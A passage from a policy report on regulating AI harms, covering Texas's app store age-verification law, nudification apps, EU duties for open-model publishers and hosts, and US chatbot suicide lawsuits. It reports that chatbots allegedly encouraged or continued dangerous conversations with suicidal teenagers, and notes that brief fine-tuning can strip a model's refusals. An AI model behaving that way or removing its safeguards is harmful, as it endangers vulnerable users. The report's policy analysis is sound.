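The main reason to place duties on app stores is that a regulator can easily find Apple and Google, but may never find the developer of a small companion app that ignores a state's chatbot law. Such an app still needs one of those two companies to reach most phones. US states mostly require the stores to check who is downloading an app, while the EU is pressing them to keep out apps that are illegal for everyone.

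### How the Texas law works

The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), SB 2420, is the first state law of this kind in force. When someone in Texas opens an app store account, the store must use a "commercially reasonable method" to verify whether they are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. The store must link a minor's account to a parent's or guardian's, after checking that this person is an adult with legal authority over the child.

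The parent then has to approve each app the child downloads and each in-app purchase the child makes. A store that accepts blanket consent for several downloads breaks the law. The rule on purchases may matter more for companion apps than the rule on downloads, because many of these apps earn money from in-app purchases.

Developers rate their own apps by age band and tell the store what led to the rating. They must also notify the store of significant changes, including new advertising, new things to buy and material changes in how the app works. The store must then ask the parent for consent again. A companion app that added a romance mode would probably need fresh consent.

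Finally, the store gives the developer each user's age band and, for minors, whether a parent has agreed. The developer must check this information, may use it only for age limits, legal compliance and safety features, and must delete it after the check. A company that receives this information can hardly claim it did not know a user was 14. In a state such as Colorado, that knowledge would trigger the chatbot law's protections for minors. It would trigger fewer duties in Texas, which is not one of the twelve states with companion bot laws.

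A breach of the Act counts as a deceptive trade practice. The Act itself sets no fine, and published figures conflict. *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (Tech Times, 2026) gives up to $10,000 per violation. *Litigation to Protect Free Speech and Interstate Commerce*, from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, gives $50,000.

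Stores and developers have a broad defence in either case. A store is not liable for getting a user's age wrong if it applies widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith, and a developer has the same protection for its age ratings. It is therefore quite possible for a 15-year-old to pass as an adult, or for a companion app to carry a rating that most parents would find absurd, without anyone breaking the law.

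### Bookstore or shopping mall

The Texas law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked it in December. He compared it to making every bookstore check the age of every customer at the door, according to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court declines request to block Texas’ app age verification law* (2026). He applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US free speech law, which requires a state to show that no less restrictive rule would achieve its aim.

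The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the law take effect provisionally in late May and gave its reasons on 4 June in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). It reasoned that downloading an app is a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange, and that Texas therefore needs only a "reasonable fit" between the rules and the goal of protecting children. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning. On 6 July the Supreme Court declined without comment to intervene, which left the law in force during the appeal.

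At the August hearing on the Texas app store law, the appeals court judges debated whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall, and they seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman (Swift, 2026, *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*).

I would not expect either comparison to settle much for companion apps, whose problem is what happens after the purchase.

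The law's breadth is its weakness as a measure against companion apps, since a parent has to approve a dictionary app in the same way as an AI girlfriend app. A law covering only companion apps would burden far less speech, but it would single out apps by their content. That could bring back strict scrutiny, so the broad version may be safer in court.

### Other states and California's alternative

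Three more states have passed versions of the Texas law, and California has chosen a different model.

| State | Main duties start | Main difference from Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | The attorney general writes rules for an approved age check |
| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Covers pre-installed apps and older accounts; only private lawsuits can enforce it |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | No exemption for emergency and crisis apps |
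| California | 1 January 2027 | Devices pass on an age bracket that parents set; covers computers too |

In Texas, Apple checks only accounts opened since 4 June 2026, so it misses teenagers who already had one. Utah lawmakers closed this large gap by extending their law to existing accounts, as KSL's *Why America's biggest companies gave up the fight* reports, but they also took enforcement away from the state. The trade group that had sued then withdrew its case, according to *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)*. Enforcement in Utah now depends on families noticing a violation and suing some of the world's richest companies.

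Louisiana removed its exemption for apps that connect people to emergency services or a crisis hotline. Alston & Bird's *Louisiana Delays App Store Accountability Effective Date to July 2027* suggests that lawmakers wanted to avoid being accused of favouring some apps for their content. The Fifth Circuit thought the equivalent Texas exemption was probably lawful, so the removal may have been unnecessary. From July 2027, children in Louisiana will need a parent's permission to install a crisis app, though they can still call a hotline directly.

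Alabama's legislature passed its app store law unanimously. The CCIA, Apple and Google's trade group, sued the attorney general over it in October 2026. The attorney general is still asking the public how age checks should work, and comments are due by 8 January, a week after the law takes effect (Everett, 2026, *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*).

California's Digital Age Assurance Act relies on whoever sets up the device to give the user's age truthfully. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), parents will be able to set a phone or computer to send app developers an age bracket, such as "under 13", without identifying the child. A parent setting up a child's first phone has little reason to lie, but a teenager setting up a second-hand laptop has a reason to claim to be older.

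In May 2025, Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced a federal bill, also called the App Store Accountability Act, that would apply the same approach nationwide.

### Who wants the stores to check ages

Meta, X and Snap sent Alabama lawmakers a joint letter supporting the law, while Apple and Google fought it. Each side wants the other to do the work. If the store checks ages, Meta has less need to run its own checks, and Apple or Google takes more of the blame for a mistake. California's law requires much less of the stores, and Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* reports that big technology companies supported it.

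Supporters without a product to sell mostly argue from parents' rights. In *Court Clears Path for Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2026), the American Principles Project welcomes the ruling, saying it gives parents more control over their children's digital lives. It seems stronger to argue on practical grounds that a parent can more easily answer one request from a store than learn the settings of twenty apps.

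Opponents include a Texas student group, which sued alongside the CCIA. Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Keeps Texas App Store Law Alive* objects on grounds of privacy and individual liberty. Small developers complain about cost, and ACT (2026), an association of app makers, told the Supreme Court that the law shifts compliance costs and liability to the companies least able to bear them, including those whose apps pose no particular risk to children. That complaint is fair for the maker of a calculator app, but developers may rely in good faith on the store's age signal, which removes the most expensive part of compliance.

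### How often age checks fail

Apple checks ages in Texas using a credit card on file, a government ID stored in Apple Wallet or other evidence it can authenticate, according to Tech Times. If Apple cannot confirm that an account belongs to an adult, the account goes through the process for minors. A teenager with a parent's card may therefore pass as an adult, and an adult with neither a card nor a suitable ID may have to find someone to act as a parent.

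Software can also estimate age from a face. In tests the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2024, the best system's average error on visa photos was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years a decade earlier. Errors were usually larger for women's faces than for men's. In early results from an Australian government trial in 2025, the software estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in 85 percent of cases.

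If the software's age estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true age, with an average error of 3.1 years, it would judge about a quarter of people aged fifteen and a half to be 18 or older. Raising the pass mark to 25 would cut that share to under 1 percent, but nearly four in five 22-year-olds would then have to prove their age in some other way. These figures assume that nobody cheats, for instance by holding the phone up to an older brother. The method is too imprecise to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, as the Texas bands require.

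ID documents are more accurate but expose more personal data. In 2025 a breach involving the chat service Discord exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal against an age decision. If the store checks age once, instead of every app doing so, there are fewer copies to steal. Texas also limits stores to the data they need for verification, consent and compliance records. But the check also means that nobody can open a new Apple account in Texas anonymously, including adults who only want to read the news.

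The age signal also creates a risk, because it tells every developer which of its users are children. An honest company can use it to turn off romantic features for them. The law forbids misuse, but Texas would struggle to enforce that ban against an anonymous developer abroad.

Requiring parental consent also lets parents know which apps their child wants. A 15-year-old who wants an app about sexuality, or one that helps with a violent father, has to ask permission unless the app meets the narrow test for crisis services. For some children, this will be worse than having no check.

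### Removing nudification apps

The Texas law allows stores to block material harmful to minors but does not require it. Age checks are the wrong tool for nudification apps, because adults have no more right than children to make fake nude images of a colleague without consent.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps that could make fake nudes in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with some in both. Together they had more than 700 million downloads, but many were general image or face-swapping apps, so most downloads may not have led to a fake nude. After the report, Apple removed more than two dozen and Google suspended several.

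The companies' rules already prohibited apps of this kind, but they failed to enforce them. The watchdog had found apps by searching for words like "nudify" and "undress", and the stores could run the same searches daily. Apps that pose as ordinary photo editors are harder to catch. The image model usually runs on the developer's server, so the developer can loosen its filters after the store has approved the app, and only repeated testing would reveal the change.

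When the EU ban on these systems took effect on 2 December, the European Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users, The Next Web reports. According to Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026), the Commission wants to know how the platforms assess the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Meta runs no comparable store, but ads on its networks have sent people to such apps.

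The questions closely match the Digital Services Act's (DSA) duties for the largest platforms, which include both app stores. The new ban strengthens the Commission's position because, under the DSA, a platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows it is hosting something illegal and does not act quickly. Before December, a store could treat a complaint about a nudification app as a matter of its own rules. Now a well-documented complaint should be enough to show that the app is illegal in the EU. The questions are only a first step, and the Commission has not accused any of the three companies of a breach.

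Removal would work less well for companion apps, most of which are legal. A store would have to judge whether a character's affection has become manipulation, without access to the conversations. Google also has a conflict of interest because it has its own chatbot to promote. The Texas Act partly addresses this conflict by stating that it does not allow stores to use its required measures anticompetitively.

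### A 15-year-old looks for a companion

Suppose a 15-year-old in Texas who has just opened his first Apple account tries to download an AI girlfriend app. His mother receives a request to approve the download and sees the app's rating. If she refuses, he can't download the app, as the system's designers intended. If she agrees, the developer learns that he is between 13 and 15, and she must approve each later purchase, but the store still doesn't see what the character says to him.

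He already has ChatGPT, which she approved for homework. If he starts confiding in it at night, the store has no reason to ask for her approval again, because the app has not changed. Most adults who seek emotional support from a chatbot seem to use general-purpose ones, so this may be the most common way around the check, and it takes no effort or deceit.

He can also visit the companion company's website in a browser, which bypasses the store. The Texas duties on developers apply only to apps that they offer through an app store, so the same company may have to ask his mother on the app but not on the web. On an Android phone he could also install the app from a file, since some companies offer these files directly. The Act's definition of an app store is wide enough that a website distributing them could count as one, though a foreign website is about as likely to comply as a foreign app.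 The law firm Pillsbury warns that the definition may cover some businesses unintentionally.

The Texas law does not apply to someone who runs a model on a laptop at home, because it covers only stores that serve mobile devices. California's law covers any general-purpose computer, including those running Linux, according to Tech Newsday's *California mandates OS-level age signals for app developers by 2027* (2026). Under that law, the program that runs the model could receive the user's age bracket, if somebody had entered it truthfully. But the program's developer does not choose which model the user loads or what character the user writes for it, and the model is a file of weights, which cannot check an age signal. The last company that could have refused the user is the one that runs the website where the user downloaded the model.

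## Duties on those who publish and host open models

People who run a model at home usually download it from a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai. A company or hobbyist published the model, and someone else may have altered it. Lawmakers can put duties on the publisher, anyone who altered the model, the website, and the person who keeps a copy. Duties that apply before release can change what every copy is able to do, while later duties mostly affect how easily people can find the model.

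### What the EU requires of publishers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and a description of the model, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it.

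A provider that makes money from the model loses this exemption. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, making money includes charging businesses for a separate licence and collecting personal data from people who download the model, unless the data is used only for security. Many open-weight models don't qualify because their licences restrict commercial use.

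The exemption never covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
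| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Ending the open-source exemption would do almost nothing to help the people in this report's examples. The exemption lifts two documentation duties, and neither would make a model give a depressed man better advice or refuse to make a fake nude image of a classmate. Only the systemic-risk duties deal with harm directly, and they apply to a few very large models. Incident reporting under those duties also depends on someone telling the publisher what happened.

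Some image models may not count as general-purpose. The European Commission sets the threshold at 10²³ calculations in training, for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. The first Stable Diffusion models, which made home image generation popular in 2022, probably fell below it, as training them took about 150,000 hours of data-centre chip time.

Article 2(12) separately exempts open-source AI systems, meaning finished products. The exemption does not apply to high-risk systems, banned systems or those with transparency duties under Article 50, so an open-source companion app must still tell users that they are talking to a machine.

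### Releasing a model in stages

A publisher can offer a model as a hosted service first, see how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. A publisher can also release the weights to a small group of researchers first. Meta tried this with LLaMA in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network.

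The AI Act does not require staged release. The case for it is strongest with cyberattacks, where GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received them. A few weeks' early access would let software companies run the model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds. Delay helps much less with sexual images, because the people depicted have no such flaws to fix. It also achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

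### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers usually make a model safer near the end of training by teaching it to refuse. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and a few dozen steps of further training are often enough to make it accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a developer could avoid this problem by never teaching the model the dangerous material.

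The researchers first used a word search to pick out training documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. A second program then separated the harmful ones from ordinary biology, and the researchers filtered those out. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then attacked them with further training on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models held up well against up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this training. That was more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

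However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, for instance through a web search. The models were also tiny compared with leading open models such as Kimi K3. Later experiments have generally supported filtering, and some suggest that it works better as models grow. OpenAI had also removed some weapons-related material from the training data of gpt-oss before its staff tried to make that model dangerous.

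Filtering training data probably works better for removing facts than skills. A developer can leave out most papers on enhancing a virus and still train a good general model. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so thoroughly filtering out that knowledge would make the model a poor coding assistant.

Data cleaning, one of the safeguards in Recital 12 of the amending regulation, can also keep nudity out of an image model. But nudity is much easier to add back than missing knowledge of biology, because a hobbyist can make a small add-on file from a modest set of pictures. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in late 2022, but many users kept the earlier version, and the company loosened its filter within weeks.

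Removing illegal pictures from the training data is not enough to prevent child abuse images, because a model that has learned what children look like, and separately what naked adults look like, can combine the two. The publisher would also have to leave out either children or nudity, and nudity is the obvious choice. Some legitimate artists would lose a tool, though they could add the capability back.

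Unlike these users, someone who confides in a chatbot at home has no reason to remove its safeguards, so whatever the publisher taught the model about suicidal users will still be there when he runs it. A duty to test crisis conversations before release would therefore protect him even though no company runs his chatbot. Benchmarks such as *DistressBench* already exist, but no such duty applies to models below the systemic-risk line. This seems to be one of the easier gaps to close.

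### Who answers for an altered model

People who download open models often train them further, which is known as fine-tuning. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) counts them as providers of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

The line applies only to outsiders who modify a model. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, further training by the original provider never produces a new model, so the provider stays responsible for the specialised versions it makes. An outsider who crosses the line has duties only for the modification.

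Home users fall far below the threshold. For the smallest model that counts as general-purpose, a third of the computing used to train the original is about 3.3 × 10²² calculations. A good gaming graphics card performs at most roughly 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so it would have to run continuously for more than ten years to reach that. Making an add-on file for one person's face might take an hour on the same card, or about one ninety-thousandth of the threshold.

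Lowering the computing threshold would achieve little, because the duties it triggers mostly concern documentation and copyright. The amount of computing used to change a model is also a poor measure of how harmful the change is, since removing a model's refusals can take very little. The ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people uses a better test, because it depends partly on a system's purpose, but it probably misses most hobbyists for other reasons.

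### What model hosts must do under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to any host that offers its service in the EU, wherever the company is based. The host must let people report illegal content electronically. If a report is precise enough to make the illegality clear without a detailed legal study, the law treats the host as knowing about it. The host must then act quickly or lose its protection from liability. If it removes something, it must also tell the uploader why.

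The DSA does not let governments impose a general duty on hosts to search for illegal uploads. The extra duty to assess systemic risks probably does not apply to Hugging Face or Civitai, which seem too small. A model can therefore stay online until someone complains.

Hosts can find it hard to tell whether a file is illegal. A fake nude of a real woman often is, but the file on Civitai may be an add-on trained on her ordinary holiday photos, with a description about portraits. The add-on probably is not an "AI system", so the new ban may not make it unlawful.

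She has a better argument under data protection law. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board gave the example of a model trained on one person's voice recordings to imitate that person, and said such a model cannot count as anonymous. The same reasoning fits a file built to reproduce one person's face. The uploader would then need a lawful basis for publishing it, and under *Lindqvist* publishing on an open website is not a private activity. But she has to find the file before she can report it, and most people never search a model host for files that depict them.

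The Court of Justice's *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025 may require model hosts to check some uploads without waiting for a report. A Romanian advertising site had carried a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. The Court held that the site had to check advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and could not use the hosting exemption to escape data protection law. The site had reserved the right to use the advertisements for its own purposes, so the ruling may not extend to model hosts.

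Civitai's role may also matter, because EU courts protect neutral hosts. Its "bounties" feature let users pay others to make content for them. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied all the public requests over 14 months and found that tools for steering AI models dominated the market. A company that runs a paid market in such tools has a weaker claim to be a mere storage provider.

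### How payment companies changed Civitai

Payment companies forced Civitai to restrict content in ways the DSA had not, although the DSA had applied to hosts for more than a year. The first changes came in April 2025, when Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

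Even so, Civitai could no longer accept cards from 23 May 2025, so users could not start memberships or buy "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The day before, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. It said this was a condition of continuing talks with specialist payment companies and had to be finished within the week.

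Law played some part, as Civitai also attributed the change to new AI rules in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). In July another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, and said the restriction was temporary (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025)).

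Unlike regulators, payment companies can act within days and without showing that a particular file is illegal. These advantages also make them poor rule-makers. Nobody elected them, an artist whose lawful work is removed cannot appeal to a court, and they can relax their rules as quietly as they tightened them. They also have no power over sites that take no payments.

### Whether removal lowers use

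Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users organised on Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face. A few months earlier, Hawkins and colleagues had counted almost 35,000 such models, nearly all on Civitai. The two lists differ, but comparing them suggests that the archive held perhaps a seventh of the models previously available.

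Removal probably cut use by less than six sevenths, because the people who saved the files probably started with the most popular, and others will have kept private copies. It still had an effect, even though copies survived. On Civitai, a casual visitor could search a tag, see sample pictures, and generate an image on the site without owning a graphics card. Finding an archive and setting up software at home takes more work, and many people will not bother.

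There is little direct evidence of how many fewer fakes people made after the removal. Researchers could partly answer this by comparing downloads from the archive with earlier downloads of the same files from Civitai. A better test would also track the number of fakes on the sites where people post them.

Removing hosted models should work best against people who act on impulse and worst against organised offenders, who already share models on dark web forums.

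### Britain's offence of possessing an abuse model

Britain's new offence of making, possessing or supplying tools for child sexual abuse images targets what the UK government calls "optimised" models, which had not been illegal in Britain before. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers any "thing" made or adapted for the purpose, including programs, electronic information and services, so prosecutors need not decide whether a file is a model or a system. A general image model falls outside the offence because nobody made it for that purpose.

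A model host commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes it after finding out. This resembles the DSA's rule, except that a host that knowingly leaves the file up risks a criminal conviction. Managers who consented to the offence or deliberately ignored it can also be guilty, and the offence extends to British people and companies acting abroad.

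A person who receives such a model without asking for it has a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. So does someone who did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Other defences cover the intelligence services, the communications regulator Ofcom, and work to prevent or investigate crime. There is no separate defence for academic research.

Safety researchers also face a problem with ordinary models, because testing whether a model can produce abuse images may mean producing them. To address this, ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. University researchers without this approval may avoid the subject.

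In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the definition includes some drawn and cartoon images, while Scotland's version in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers only photographs and images that look like photographs.

The offence was not yet in force in late August. It starts only when ministers name a day under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities decide separately. The parallel offence for tools that make fake nudes of adults has been in force since 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). That offence covers making and supplying a tool, but not merely having one.

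Once the possession offence takes effect, it will be the only rule in this section that applies to copies people already have. It will also cover file sharing, since a person who shares a file over a peer-to-peer network both possesses and supplies it. To enforce it, the police will still have to find the computer that holds the file.

### Four proposals

Four broader ideas come up in debates about open models. A duty of care would require hosts to take reasonable steps against harmful uploads without waiting for a report. Licensing would require publishers to get official permission before releasing certain models. Identity checks would record who downloads a model. Liability would make publishers pay for harm they could have prevented.

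| Proposal | Copies already out | Hosts abroad | File sharing | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care on hosts | Slows re-uploading to large sites | Weak without payment companies or blocking | No effect | Low if limited to specialised files |
| Licensing | No effect | Weak if the publisher is abroad too | No effect once anyone leaks the file | High |
| Identity checks | No effect | Weak | One verified person can share the file | Moderate to high |
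| Liability for publishers | No effect, except on how old models are followed up | Depends on assets within reach of a court | Still applies to the original publisher | High if strict, low if tied to basic precautions |

Existing copies are less of a problem for language models than for image models. A chatbot from 2025 will look dated in a few years, and an attacker will want the newest model for hacking. An image model from 2024 can already make convincing fake sexual images of a classmate, and a better one adds little. New rules on release can therefore do more against cyberattacks than against fake sexual images.

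**A duty of care on hosts** is the most promising of the four for sexual images. A host can search names, tags and descriptions for models of real people, as Hawkins and colleagues did. It can also keep digital fingerprints of removed files and block identical copies. A small change to the file defeats the fingerprint, but people who archive models often want the exact original. Because the DSA bans general monitoring, EU lawmakers would have to limit the duty to known types of file.

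Hugging Face or Civitai could screen for harmful specialised models without restricting general ones, so most researchers would notice no change. Models with a legitimate use, such as reproducing an actor's likeness with permission, are harder to judge. Before publishing any model of an identifiable person, a host could ask the uploader for evidence of that person's consent.

Some offenders will move to a host in a country that ignores the rule, and this is the strongest objection to it. But people downloaded so many of these models from Civitai largely because the site was easy to find and use, and an obscure foreign host would struggle to match that. Governments could also press payment companies and search engines to drop such a host, though this would again raise the objections to letting payment companies set the rules.

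**Licensing** suits the most capable models better than the ones used to make fake nudes. An authority could reasonably want to test a model that finds software flaws before it is published. Licensing small image models would bring thousands of applications from hobbyists, and many others would publish anonymously instead of applying. Several leading open models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, which can publish in China, so a European licence would restrict European researchers more than anyone who meant harm. The EU's systemic-risk duties already require testing without making publishers wait for permission, which seems a better balance unless that testing proves unreliable.

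**Identity checks** would take away one of the main benefits of open models, which is that a person can get a private model without leaving a record. Some publishers on Hugging Face already ask users for contact details before a download. Offenders on the dark web forums fear identification enough to ban members who use hosted services, so checks would probably deter some people. But the LLaMA leak shows how easily checks can be defeated. The EU's open-source exemption also discourages them, because a publisher can lose it by collecting personal data. Checks make the most sense for a few specialised models that only researchers need, such as one that predicts how a virus would change.

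**Liability for publishers** would give them an incentive to take precautions before release, without requiring a regulator's approval. Its effect would depend on how lawmakers define fault. If publishers had to pay whenever somebody misused their models, universities and small companies would stop publishing, as AlgorithmWatch fears. A narrower rule could make publishers liable only for skipping known, affordable precautions, such as removing illegal images from the training data or testing how the model answers a suicidal user. A large company could insure against that liability, and a student who published an ordinary model with a sensible test report would face little risk of it.

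Even the narrow rule would be hard to apply to an image made at home. The woman in the picture seldom knows who made it, let alone which model or add-on they used, and a court would want to know both before ordering a publisher to pay.

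## Compensation through the courts

Most of the rules described so far lead to fines paid to the state, whereas liability law lets injured people claim compensation, even when no professional deployer was involved. A person harmed by a chatbot at home can sue the company that made it, as can the family of someone who died. Dozens of families have done so in the United States since 2024, and the EU has rewritten its liability rules to cover software.

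### What a claimant must show

US claimants mostly sue for negligence or under strict product liability. In a negligence claim, they must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a strict product liability claim, they need not prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, for example because of its design or a missing warning. Either way, they must also prove that the failure or defect caused damage.

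Strict liability normally applies to products, not services, so companies have a reason to call their chatbots services. US courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site. But SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that an influential restatement of US law allows courts to treat software as a product if people distribute and use it much like a physical one. A chatbot that gives millions of people the same software resembles a mass-produced product more than a personal service.

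### Why causation is hard to prove after a suicide

A court has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and many of the people in these cases were already at risk. In California the company's conduct only has to have been a substantial factor in the death, so earlier suicidal thoughts do not automatically defeat a claim.

Courts in many states have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between someone else's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions if the defendant caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse, or had a special duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does. Families therefore have good reason to argue that a chatbot acted as a therapist.

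Statistics may not help an individual family. Suppose that people who confided heavily in a chatbot killed themselves 1.5 times as often as similar people who did not. The chatbot would then account for one in three of those deaths, so in any single case it probably would not have caused the death. Civil courts generally ask what is more likely than not, so the suicide rate among heavy users would have to be more than twice that of similar people before statistics alone could prove a case. Chat records are better evidence because they show what the person wrote, what the chatbot answered and in what order.

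### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI character based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. According to her account, as summarised in Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, he asked the character whether she wanted him to come home to her, the character said yes, and he shot himself moments later. No court tested these allegations at trial.

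The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the character's words were speech protected by the First Amendment and that the app was a service rather than a product. At that stage a US judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue, including claims for product liability and wrongful death. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Futurism reports.

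Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is fairly clearly a defect in the app. The character's answer to Setzer's last question is much closer to expression, although it may matter most to a jury. A claimant can partly avoid this limit by attacking the design that made such an answer likely. Garcia (2025) took a similar approach in written testimony to the US Senate, criticising a memory feature that she said builds a psychiatric profile of children.

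Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. She therefore did not rule out constitutional protection for chatbot output, and she could have reached a different view later in the case.

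Critics think she asked the wrong question. The free speech group FIRE argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that a developer makes expressive choices when it trains a model, so the output carries the developer's speech. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, partly blames the defendants for focusing on listeners' rights, which obscured who was speaking. The critics have a point about chatbots that a company deliberately trains to express a view. Their argument is weaker where the company says it never intended the harmful answer, because that answer is then hard to describe as the company's message.

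Google was a defendant because Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working there, and because it rehired them and licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024. Google said the companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app. Conway allowed the claims over Google's alleged role in developing the app to proceed.

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others that families had brought in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms. The settlement did not establish fault, and because it ended the case, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Courts elsewhere may cite her order but do not have to follow it.

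### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named its second chatbot law, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to their complaint, ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used similar technology to stop requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

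OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals could help OpenAI, as evidence that the safeguard worked as intended, but they could also help the plaintiffs, because they suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

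Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* that OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the chatbot. Under US product law, manufacturers generally have to guard against misuse they can foresee. If the court applies this rule, the defence will be difficult, because OpenAI later estimated that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning.

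In February 2026 a California court grouped Adam's case with others, initially twelve in all, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the claimants' own breakdown of eight of them. Five of the eight concerned deaths, and three of the people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Liability law therefore offers a way to seek compensation for harm to adults, whom most state chatbot laws protect only lightly.

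Four of the eight cases also relied on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim counts as carelessness. Future claimants may be able to apply this rule to breaches of the new chatbot laws. A company without a legally required crisis protocol would then find it much harder to argue that it had been careful.

By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is still whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. The families answer that OpenAI's choice to put emotional intimacy before safety is a design defect.

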